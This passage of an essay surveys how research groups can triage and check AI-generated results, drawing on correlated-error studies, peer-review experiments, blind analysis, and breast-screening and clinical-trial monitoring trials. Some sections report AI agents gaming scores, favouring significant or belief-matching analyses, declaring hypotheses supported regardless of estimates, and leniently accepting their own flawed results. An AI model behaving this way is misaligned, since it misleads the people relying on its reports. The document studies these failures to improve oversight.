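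*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates when every kind of item has some chance of being checked and when, among items with the same recorded features, the decision to check is unrelated to the truth. The omissions example breaks the first condition, and the colleagues' doubts break the second. Reading items chosen at random meets both, which is the main theoretical argument for reserving some reading time for it.

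A group may get part of the benefit by assigning results more or less at random to readers with different habits. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences because one person may check an item that another would have skipped. Errors of a type that no reader would choose to check still go undetected.

### When producers and checkers make the same mistakes

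If two checkers each miss 30% of errors independently, both will miss only 9%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, points out that when checkers have the same blind spots, the share they both miss approaches the share each one misses, here 30%. The same problem arises when one model produces a result and a similar model scores it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting, but a checker that picks the same wrong option still misses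 the error. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

Suppose a producer gets 60 answers wrong, and a second model gets 30 of those same questions wrong. If the two models agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 18 times. A score that flags disagreement would rate all 18 as safe. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

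Adding more models and taking a vote doesn't help if too many of them share the mistake. Kuhle, whose reading rule appeared in the previous section, works out the limit for an AI summary that reports the majority view of a large literature. A share s of the papers repeat one AI's answer, and the rest are independent and each correct with probability q. When the AI is wrong, only q(1 − s) of the papers are correct, so the majority is right only if s is below

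1 − 1/(2q).

At q = 0.8 the threshold is 0.375. If AI-written papers copy the AI's answer only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.75. If an AI referee rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, the threshold falls to about 0.17. If the referee rejects more than three-quarters of those papers, the summary repeats the AI's error even if the AI wrote none of the papers. The same arithmetic applies to a large panel of automatic checkers that vote on whether a result is right.

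*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote that failed this way. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

Triage may work better if a result goes to a reader whenever any checker objects. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in AI-written code and documents. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from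 using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Acting on every objection also gives readers more to read. Each of Litvak's systems made between 125 and 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were correct.

### Results made to satisfy the score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success until parents learn the rule and buy books that nobody reads. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. In the paper's model, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting items, and the other can alter an item before the rule is applied. The second player gets 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, minus a penalty for any alteration, so they alter an item that would be rejected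 whenever the penalty for getting it accepted is less than 2.

Suppose a research group skips close reading of any result with at least 10 robustness checks (reruns under different assumptions), because sound results usually have more than 10. Suppose also that avoiding close reading is worth 2 units of effort to a producer. If each added check takes 0.1 units, even a result with no checks can reach 10 for 1 unit. The group could raise the bar to 30, which would be worth reaching only for producers whose results already had more than 10. The bar would again separate sound results from faulty ones, but producers of sound results would have to add pointless checks. If an AI agent can add a check for 0.001 units, the bar would have to rise to about 2,010. A score should therefore use features that are hard for a faulty result to acquire, such as acceptance by a proof assistant.

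Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret isn't a robust solution, because the rule can leak or outsiders can work it out from past decisions. AI agents may not need to know the rule. If a faulty analysis has a 5% chance of passing the score and an agent produces 20 independent versions, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The score then does worse than random choice if faulty results are selected this way more than sound ones and end up looking safer.

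You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, ask when producers stop trying to be right. A producer puts a share e of its effort into sound work and the rest into looking good. If v is the chance that someone verifies the work, the payoff is

f(e) + (1 − v)γ(1 − e),

where f(e) is the return on sound work and γ is how well polish pays when nobody verifies. Effort on sound work falls to zero once (1 − v)γ reaches f′(0), the return on the first bit of such effort. With f(e) = e − e²/2 and γ = 1.25, a producer who expects verification 60% of the time puts half of its effort into sound work. At 20%, it puts in none.

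Scores can still look reliable at that point. The paper's formula for the correlation between score and true quality is 1/√(1 + (1 − v)²R), where R is the variance of the score's errors divided by the variance of true quality. With v = 0.2 and R = 0.25, the correlation is 0.93. The formula treats each score as an average of verified and unverified judgments. If reviewers instead verify some papers and not others, the formula should use (1 − v) in place of (1 − v)², which gives 0.91. Neither version accounts for changes in true quality after producers stop working on it, so a high correlation in past data is little reassurance.

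### Measuring a convenient stand-in

A score can also predict its target well and still mislead if the target is only a stand-in for what matters. In one widely used American health score, for example, the cost of patients' care stood in for how ill they were.

Suppose a research group trains a score to predict which results will fail when someone reruns the code, because failed reruns are easy to record. Of 1,000 results, 50 reach a wrong conclusion and 100 would fail a rerun. Most of the failures are exploratory scripts with missing files, and only 2 of the 100 reach a wrong conclusion. If the score predicted failed reruns perfectly and staff read the 100 results it flagged, they would find 2 wrong conclusions, while reading 100 results at random would find about 5. The group could discover this by reading some results at random and recording both whether the conclusion was wrong and whether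 the code ran.

When a risk score predicts a stand-in for the real outcome, it often also has selective labels, meaning that the stand-in is observed only for some cases. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which sets out a framework for both problems, notes that courts use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending and can observe it only for defendants released on bail. Such a score can be wrong because rearrest is not the same as reoffending, and also because it has no outcomes for defendants who were not released.

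Adding more data won't necessarily fix a bad stand-in. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a common view that extra data can only improve a score, because an algorithm will discard whatever doesn't help. That reasoning applies only to predicting the recorded target, which here is the stand-in. In the rerun example, adding the age of a script's software might improve predictions of failed reruns while moving even more of the wrong conclusions out of the top 100.

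## Laboratory experiments on how expectation changes scrutiny

A risk score can determine which results people read, but readers' own expectations also affect how hard they look for mistakes. Psychologists have studied this mostly by giving people the same evidence with different conclusions.

### Same methods, opposite results

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal a paper about an invented experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity after being rewarded for it. Behaviourists generally denied that this happens. Every copy had the same introduction and methods. In one version the results supported the behaviourist view, and in another Mahoney swapped two curves so that the results contradicted it. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results supported the behaviourist view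 and 2.4 when they contradicted it.

The finding most relevant to triage came from a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. The paper said that eight children were divided into groups of three, but a table listed 12 children. Ten of the 14 reviewers who read unwelcome results pointed this out, compared with 3 of the 12 who read welcome ones. These groups are very small, and the other versions fit the pattern less well. When the results were ambiguous, 7 of 13 reviewers pointed out the error if the paper interpreted the results as supporting behaviourism, but only 4 of 14 did if it interpreted them as contradicting it.

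Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues later ran a larger trial, with more than 200 reviewers and five errors planted in each manuscript, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version reporting no difference and 0.41 in the version with a positive result. They caught about twice as many errors in the no-difference version but still missed more than four-fifths of them. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later experiment that also found a preference for significant results, though not a huge one.

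Readers don't always expect a positive result, so some researchers have measured belief directly. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it, and those whose prediction came true rated the methods more highly. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found the same pattern among advanced science graduate students, and the effect was larger when beliefs were stronger. He also found it among practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, whom he recruited from parapsychological and sceptical organisations, according to a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013).

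The best-known experiment of this kind is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). Guess and Coppock (2020) describe and repeat it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* The original participants were 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each read two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, and rated how well each was done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6, and opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Guess and Coppock found similar gaps among 118 people online.

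A second claim from 1979 has held up less well. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence makes both sides more extreme, but they relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared views before and after the experiment has found this effect. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe polarisation as real but infrequent. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw on each side, people's views moved in the direction of the evidence, even if they had initially opposed the position it supported. Readers can therefore rate an unwelcome study poorly and still learn from it. The low rating matters for triage, though, if it determines which studies get a second look.

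It is unclear whether skill makes the problem better or worse. Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2013) reported that the most numerate people were the most biased when interpreting political data. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found motivated reasoning overall but did not find that numeracy increased it, and *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other studies that failed to find this effect.

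### Who gets a second check

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied whether people recheck unwelcome results, which is different from judging a study harshly. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the procedure. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who had been led to believe that no change meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to test themselves again. However, someone who feels well would find such a result surprising as well as unwelcome.

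Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed recordings of 12 meetings in three molecular biology laboratories, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results. The scientists had not expected 223 of these results. They first blamed the method for 196 of them and revised or reconsidered a theory for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 appeared again. The scientists then took those 84 more seriously, offering theoretical explanations for 51 and methodological ones for 33.

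Expected results typically led straight to the next planned experiment, so nobody knows how many of the 194 would have failed to recur if they had been treated the same way as the unexpected ones. This is the selective labels problem from the previous section, with the scientists' expectations acting as the score.

The same paper suggests that repetition can overcome this initial doubt. In a simulation, 32 participants judged whether a pill improved mood. At first, they gave less weight to strong data if the proposed mechanism was implausible than if it was plausible. After 40 simulated patients, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a real laboratory, though, repetition happens only if someone decides to repeat the experiment.

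### AI agents and convenient analyses

AI agents also choose between analyses, and the evidence that beliefs affect those choices is mixed. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that giving agents a belief shifted their analyses towards it, even though they weren't asked for any particular result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested a stronger instruction, which told two agents to choose the defensible analysis that best matched a hypothesis. One agent's estimates hardly changed, but it almost always declared the hypothesis supported. The other agent's share of positive, significant estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, although the instruction was meant to raise it. A reader who compared only the estimates would have missed the first agent's biased conclusions.

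Agents may favour significant results even when they aren't defending an opinion. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reran an agent on resampled versions of its data and found it more than twice as likely to choose its original analysis when the estimate was significant. In the original run, the agent had tried six welfare-related outcomes and kept one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Its prompt favoured immigration, but 11 of 20 runs with an anti-immigration prompt chose the same analysis. This suggests the assigned opinion mattered less than the search for a clear result.

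Agents can also be lenient when they check their own work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined the records of 64 submissions from nine agents working on open scientific problems and found agents accepting results despite contradictory evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that concluded no model could exceed 85% accuracy on data it had generated itself, although it had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data. The agent asked whether its data might be unrealistically hard, called this plausible, and then dismissed the possibility for irrelevant reasons.

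Researchers could test rechecking more directly by planting the same bug in pairs of analyses, one with a result the agent expects and one with a result that contradicts its expectation. They could then count how often the agent rechecks the code in each case.

### Which errors survive

*Asymmetric scrutiny* means checking unwelcome or unexpected results more closely than welcome or expected ones. It can remove many errors and still make the overall conclusion less accurate.

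Suppose a new training method improves a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but the research group expects 12. Agents measure the improvement 100 times. They correctly get 10 in 60 runs, but one bug makes the result 12 in 20 runs and another makes it 8 in the remaining 20. The errors cancel out, so the average is 10.

The staff have time to recheck 20 runs, so they choose the ones that gave 8, and they fix 16 of them. That leaves only 24 wrong answers, but 20 of those match the group's expectation, and the average has risen to 10.32. Running the experiment more often wouldn't remove this bias if the staff kept checking the same way. If they had rechecked 20 randomly chosen runs with the same success rate, about 34 wrong answers would remain, but the average would still be about 10.

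A group that plans to use results individually might reasonably prefer 24 errors to 34, but a group that plans to combine them should worry more about the direction of the errors.

Errors in published papers show a similar bias. Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (Mis)reporting of Statistical Results in Psychology Journals*, recalculated p-values from the test statistics printed in papers. Some of the errors they found changed whether a result was statistically significant, and these errors were often in line with the researchers' expectations. Asymmetric scrutiny would produce this pattern, because researchers have more reason to check a disappointing p-value, but deliberate misreporting or journals' preference for significant results would produce it too.

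### When it makes sense to check surprises first

Surprising results can deserve more scrutiny because they are more likely to be wrong. Fugelsang and colleagues make this argument about the molecular biologists, who knew that experimental mistakes were common. If the biologists had revised a theory after every odd result, they would often have done so for no good reason.

How well the argument works depends on how good the predictions are. Suppose a group predicts the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its agents' analyses give the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the group predicted. There are 100 errors in total, distributed like this:

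| Share of predictions that are right | Expected results | Errors among them | Surprising results | Errors among them |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 820 | 10 | 180 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 820 | 10 |

With good predictions, half of the surprising results are wrong, compared with about 1% of the expected ones, so the staff should check the surprising results first. If the predictions are no better than chance, surprise doesn't help find errors. If they are usually wrong, most errors are among the expected results, but the group would have a warning because most of its results would be surprising.

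The biologists' results matched their expectations only 47% of the time. If their predictions had been yes-or-no guesses, surprise would have been almost useless for identifying wrong results. Real predictions are usually more specific, so theirs may still have been informative. About 45% of the unexpected results they followed up did not recur, which suggests that their doubts were often justified, but there were no similar follow-ups of expected results for comparison.

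The table also assumes that errors are unrelated to what the group expects, but some common errors are related to it. For example, if test data leak into a model's training data, a new method can look better than it is. If the group hopes for an improvement, this error will be among the results it expected.

The argument also requires the result to be improbable, not merely unwelcome. A developer may welcome a finding that its model is safe for reasons unrelated to whether the finding is true. Automated surprise ratings avoid the influence of the developer's hopes, but they depend on the probabilities assigned by the model that produces them.

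Another reason to look at surprises is that some of them are discoveries. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite research that traced important discoveries by famous scientists to a habit of attending to surprising results. Even so, in the best case above, checking only surprises leaves 10 errors undetected among the 820 expected results.

### Blind analysis

Physicists have a remedy that doesn't require good predictions. In *blind analysis*, researchers hide the answer from themselves until they have finished checking the method. Klein and Roodman (2005) review the practice in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, and MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue in *Blind Analysis* that other sciences should use it more. The usual steps are:

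1. The researchers choose what to hide. Software might add a secret constant to the final number, scramble the labels of the groups, or conceal the part of the data where a signal would appear.
2. They write and debug the analysis using the altered data, simulations, or data that cannot reveal the answer.
3. They agree which checks the analysis must pass, and what they will do if the answer looks strange.
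4. They fix the analysis, reveal the answer and report it. If they later find a genuine bug, they correct it and disclose that they made the change after seeing the answer.

In the example with 100 runs, the group could blind the staff by adding the same secret number to every answer. If the number were 3, the staff would see 60 runs at 13, 20 at 15 and 20 at 11. Both smaller clusters would look odd, and the staff could not tell which one matched their expectation. If they rechecked 10 runs from each smaller cluster and fixed 8 in each, 24 wrong answers would remain. Twelve would be too high and 12 too low, so the average would be exactly 10 after subtracting the 3, and blinding would have removed the bias without extra rechecks.

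Blind analysis has other drawbacks. The group needs software to hide the answer and a way to keep it secret, and it must wait longer to see its result. Some mistakes are easiest to spot when the final number is absurd, so hiding the number delays their discovery. Blind analysis also suits exploratory work poorly, because researchers may not know what to hide until they have looked at the data. With an AI agent, the secret must be stored where the agent can't read it, and the agent must not be able to recover the answer by rerunning the analysis on the original data.

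Hiding the results also doesn't make people careful. Mahoney sent one group of reviewers a paper without any results, and only 5 of 14 noticed the impossible number of children. This group had one clue instead of two, so the comparison with the other groups isn't exact.

Some journals apply a similar idea to peer review. *Registered Reports* describes a format in which reviewers judge a study's design before there are any results, so they can't invent objections to an outcome they dislike. This is harder for research on language models, because anyone can try an existing model before writing down a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis of a model that has not yet been released.

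### How triage changes the reader

Triage also creates expectations. In the first section's example, 30% of the flagged results were wrong, compared with only about 2% of the others, so a reader who knows whether a result was flagged has a reason to read it more or less carefully.

Rare errors may be easier to miss even without a label. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people searching cluttered images for target objects missed a much larger share of them when few images contained one, partly because they gave up sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that many of these misses were hasty key presses, since most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors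 in Visual Search Tasks*, found that allowing corrections did not solve the problem in simulated baggage screening, although short periods with frequent targets and feedback did help.

Reading a proof takes far longer than scanning an image, so this effect may be a different size for proofs. If something similar happens, it weakens random checks of unflagged results. In the previous section's example, 900 unread results contained 42 errors, and reading 50 at random gave a 91% chance of finding at least one. If readers recognise only half of the errors they see, that chance falls to about 69%, and the estimated number of errors is half what it should be. A group could measure how many errors its readers miss by planting known errors in the sample.

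Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was correct, though the most experienced were less affected. Part of this gap exists because correct suggestions helped them. For a research group, the danger is that a faulty result with a low risk score is less likely to be read, and that anyone who does read it is less likely to notice the fault.

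The group can reduce this danger by hiding the scores and mixing the piles. If staff read the 100 flagged results together with 50 random ones from the other 900, about 31 of the 150 would be wrong. Errors would be fairly common throughout the reading, and a low score couldn't reassure anyone. Staff would lose any hints the score gives about where to look, but they could see it after recording a first verdict.

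## Randomised trials of reading some cases less closely

In breast screening and the supervision of clinical trials, researchers have randomly assigned real cases either to close checking regardless of risk or to checking that depends on estimated risk.

The main examples are *non-inferiority* trials, which test whether a less labour-intensive method is worse than the usual one by more than a margin set in advance. The less labour-intensive method passes if the whole confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, falls inside the margin.

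### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether one radiologist is enough when an AI system gives the mammogram a low risk score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results, from 80,033 women.

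Software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 to 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The 2025 analysis covered all 105,934 women in the trial, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews its results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the cancers that emerged after screening.

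| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| *First 80,033 women* | | |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers detected | 244 | 203 |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| *Whole trial* | | |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

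AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. The rise in detected cancers fell just short of statistical significance in 2023 (p = 0.052) but reached it in 2025. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that false positives did not rise significantly in the 2025 analysis.

In the 2023 analysis, the 2,875 women with the top score of 10 made up about 7% of the AI group but had 208 of its 244 detected cancers. Radiologists found another 30 cancers among the 6,351 women who scored 8 or 9, and only six among the 30,464 who scored 1 to 7. Mammograms from the women who scored 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group. MASAI did not test leaving such examinations unread, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

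### Cancers found between screenings

A count of detected cancers can't show whether a score causes undertriage. If nobody had read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, radiologists would have missed 36 cancers but still found 208, slightly more than the 203 in the control group. Extra detections are also not always a benefit. The AI group had 60 *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group, and some of these might never have caused harm.

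*Interval cancers* are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the test of undertriage because they are found through symptoms or other medical care, whatever the score and however many radiologists read the mammogram. If single reading had missed many more cancers, the AI group should have had more interval cancers.

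The AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers. The ratio of its rate to the other group's was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI narrowly met its margin, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. If the two groups had had equal numbers of interval cancers, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.3, and the trial would have missed its margin even with more than 100,000 women.

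The margin is also looser than it looks, because many interval cancers are not reading errors. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers, using categories that included "true negative" for mammograms that had rightly been cleared. The MASAI researchers cite studies in which only about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening. If a quarter of interval cancers were avoidable and the reading method affected only those, an 18% rise in the total would mean about 70% more avoidable misses. The best estimate is still that the AI group did no worse.

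The 2023 MASAI paper also gives an example of selective labels making a score look better than it is. In earlier studies of this software, 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Some interval cancers were invisible at screening, so the comparison somewhat understates the software's performance.

MASAI also introduced triage and marks on suspicious areas together in the AI group, and the marks may have prevented enough misses to make up for any harm from single reading. A research group that copied only the triage could not assume it would get the same result. The trial used one reading centre, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Sánchez points out that none of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

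### Checking clinical trials according to risk

Organisations that run clinical trials send monitors to the participating hospitals and clinics to compare the reported data with patients' records. Chêne and Journot (2006), in *OPTIMON*, put monitoring at 20–40% of the cost of the research. Risk-adapted monitoring reduces this cost by checking fewer patients and less data where the risk seems low. This kind of monitoring resembles the triage of AI results more closely than mammography does, because the monitors are looking for mistakes in research.

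*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the German ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At sites with extensive monitoring, monitors checked all the data for every patient. At risk-adapted sites, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only 20% or 50% of patients, depending on the trial's risk and any problems at the site. In low-risk trials, they visited each of these sites only once and checked the patients recruited by then.

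Auditors who did not know which method a site had used then examined the records of 1,618 patients. They found at least one uncorrected major violation for 64.2% of patients at extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at sites with risk-adapted monitoring. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the effect on the log-odds scale was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. This interval was within the margin of 0.60, so risk-adapted monitoring met the criterion for non-inferiority. Monitors spent 2.7 times as long on site under the extensive method.

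This is weaker support for triage than it first appears. Brosteanu and colleagues expected violations in 5–10% of patients and chose a margin that would allow a rise from 7% to 12%. At the rate they found, the same margin would allow a rise from 64% to about 77%. The confidence interval was much narrower than that and rules out a benefit of more than 8.2 percentage points from extensive monitoring. But extensive monitoring still left major violations in 64% of patients, so matching it is not a demanding standard. Many of the violations came from complicated trial rules, and checking records afterwards could not undo them.

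A combined outcome can also hide a difference in a serious type of error. ADAMON's auditors found 290 serious adverse events, such as deaths or hospital admissions, that sites had reported late or not at all. Under extensive monitoring, 18% of these had never been reported, compared with 31% under risk-adapted monitoring. The comparison was exploratory, but a research group should count its most harmful errors separately.

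OPTIMON, a French study with a similar design, did not show that risk-adapted monitoring was non-inferior to full monitoring. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022) reports that OPTIMON randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies and analysed 759 patients. Major problems remained for 40% of patients under risk-adapted monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. The adjusted relative difference was 8% in favour of full monitoring, and its upper confidence limit was 22%, twice the 11% non-inferiority margin. The study was too small to tell whether the risk-adapted method was worse. When Klatte wrote, the results had appeared only in a conference presentation.

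The two groups differed by type of error. Major problems with patients' eligibility affected 12% of the risk-adapted group and 6% of the full-monitoring group, while consent problems affected 7% and 10%. OPTIMON's risk-adapted method included a remote check of signatures on consent forms, which may explain the lower rate of consent problems. For AI-generated results, this suggests running a low-effort check, such as rerunning the code, on every item that allows one, and rationing only the close reading.

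*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a Cochrane review led by Klatte, combined the ADAMON and OPTIMON trials. The risk of a remaining major problem was 1.03 times as high under risk-adapted monitoring (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). The reviewers were moderately certain that the method is not inferior, although the upper end of the interval would mean a third more patients with problems.

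Two other studies in Klatte's review show how much results depend on the way researchers count errors. The START substudy randomly assigned 196 sites to either annual visits or none, with central and local checks at all of them. Researchers found violations for 6.4% of patients at visited sites and 3.8% at the others, but the visits themselves helped uncover violations, so the gap doesn't show which sites had more. ADAMON avoided this problem by sending the same kind of auditors to both groups. TEMPER, which was not randomised, paired 42 visits to sites that had triggered a warning with 42 visits to similar sites that had not. Monitors found new major problems at 88% of the visits to sites with warnings and 81% of the others. When the researchers left out problems with paperwork for renewed consent, the figures were 86% and 60%. The warnings pointed to worse sites, but more than half of the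 sites without warnings also had major problems.

The main international standard for running clinical trials, the International Council for Harmonisation's E6(R3), now favours the risk-based approach. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, quotes section 3.10 as calling for "a proportionate and risk-based approach to quality management", with monitoring on site, remotely or from a central office. According to Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, the previous version introduced risk-based monitoring and E6(R3) extends risk assessment to every stage of a trial. The guideline shows what regulators accept, but it adds no evidence that the approach catches enough errors.

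### What accuracy studies would have missed

The MASAI trial tested how radiologists behave when they see a low score and know that no colleague will read the mammogram after them. Running the software on old mammograms and counting the cancers with low scores would not have shown this. Wrong machine labels can mislead readers, so single reading with a visible score might have gone badly. Lång and colleagues showed the scores deliberately, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms about low-risk women and to look harder at high-risk ones. Each radiologist rolled a die before every session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the two groups shared the same readers. The results include any effect of the scores on radiologists' attention, though Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance on AI could grow with time.

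MASAI and ADAMON both compared triage with checking everything closely, not with an equal amount of random checking. A research group that can read only 100 of its 1,000 weekly results needs to know whether choosing them by risk score is better than choosing them at random. ADAMON didn't test this even for clinical trials, so checking a random selection of sites less closely might have worked just as well.

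A trial can also randomise only the high-risk cases. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that randomly offered MRI scans to some of the women whose mammograms had been cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. This design measures the value of extra attention for the cases the score selects, but not how many cases the score misses.

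### Could AI-generated research support such a trial?

MASAI was possible partly because Sweden's screening programme already had base rates for detected and interval cancers, which the researchers used to calculate how many women they needed. Few research groups know how often their agents are wrong, though a group could estimate this for one type of work by first reading a random sample closely. Such an estimate matters because a guess can be far off, as in ADAMON, where the planners' guess was too low by a factor of at least six.

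A *stable population* is harder to arrange. Women's cancers don't change in response to a scoring rule, and the 2023 analysis used a single version of the software. AI agents change whenever someone updates the model or the prompt, and they may learn to produce work that scores well. To have the usual 80% chance of ruling out a 20% rise in missed errors when there is really no difference, a trial needs about 470 missed errors in each half of a group's output. If each half contained ten a week, the trial would last 47 weeks, and the group would probably have replaced its agents by then. A shorter trial with fixed versions could detect only large differences. The group could still store its results and verdicts, as the MASAI researchers planned to do with their mammograms, and test later scores on them.

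AI-generated research also mostly lacks *later discovery of missed cases*, because a wrong proof doesn't produce symptoms as a missed disease can. Some errors surface when other people use the code or build on the finding, but this happens more often for popular results, so an error in an obscure one may never be found. ADAMON had the same problem and solved it with independent audits, which took an average of 2.6 hours per patient and 523 auditor days in total. A research group could audit a random sample from each half, provided its auditors are better at recognising errors than its ordinary readers.

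Because results build on each other, an error in a lemma from the triaged arm of the trial could end up in a paper from the closely read arm. ADAMON assigned whole sites rather than individual patients, partly because monitors retrain the staff they visit, which affects every patient at that site. For similar reasons, a research group should assign whole projects, so it would need many separate projects.

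No widely known trial has randomly assigned AI-generated research to risk-based or uniform reading, though a small or unpublished one could exist. The closest is the trial of 103 teams from the first section, but it varied whether the teams used AI, not how closely anyone read the results. ADAMON is a better model than MASAI for a first attempt, because it did not rely on errors turning up on their own. A trial could randomly assign half of the projects to have their results read in order of risk score and the other half in random order, with the same reading hours for each group. Auditors who don't know the assignments could then count the remaining errors.

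## Accuracy studies of emergency department triage

Emergency departments have used triage since the mid-20th century, but Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues knew of no controlled trial of whether it improves patients' outcomes (*Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, 2019). Most of the evidence comes from accuracy studies, which compare the urgency level a nurse assigned with the care the patient turned out to need.

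### How a five-level scale works

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of American emergency departments use it. A nurse answers up to four questions:

1. Does the patient need lifesaving treatment immediately? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the patient likely to get worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
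3. How many types of resource, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
4. Are the patient's vital signs abnormal? If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

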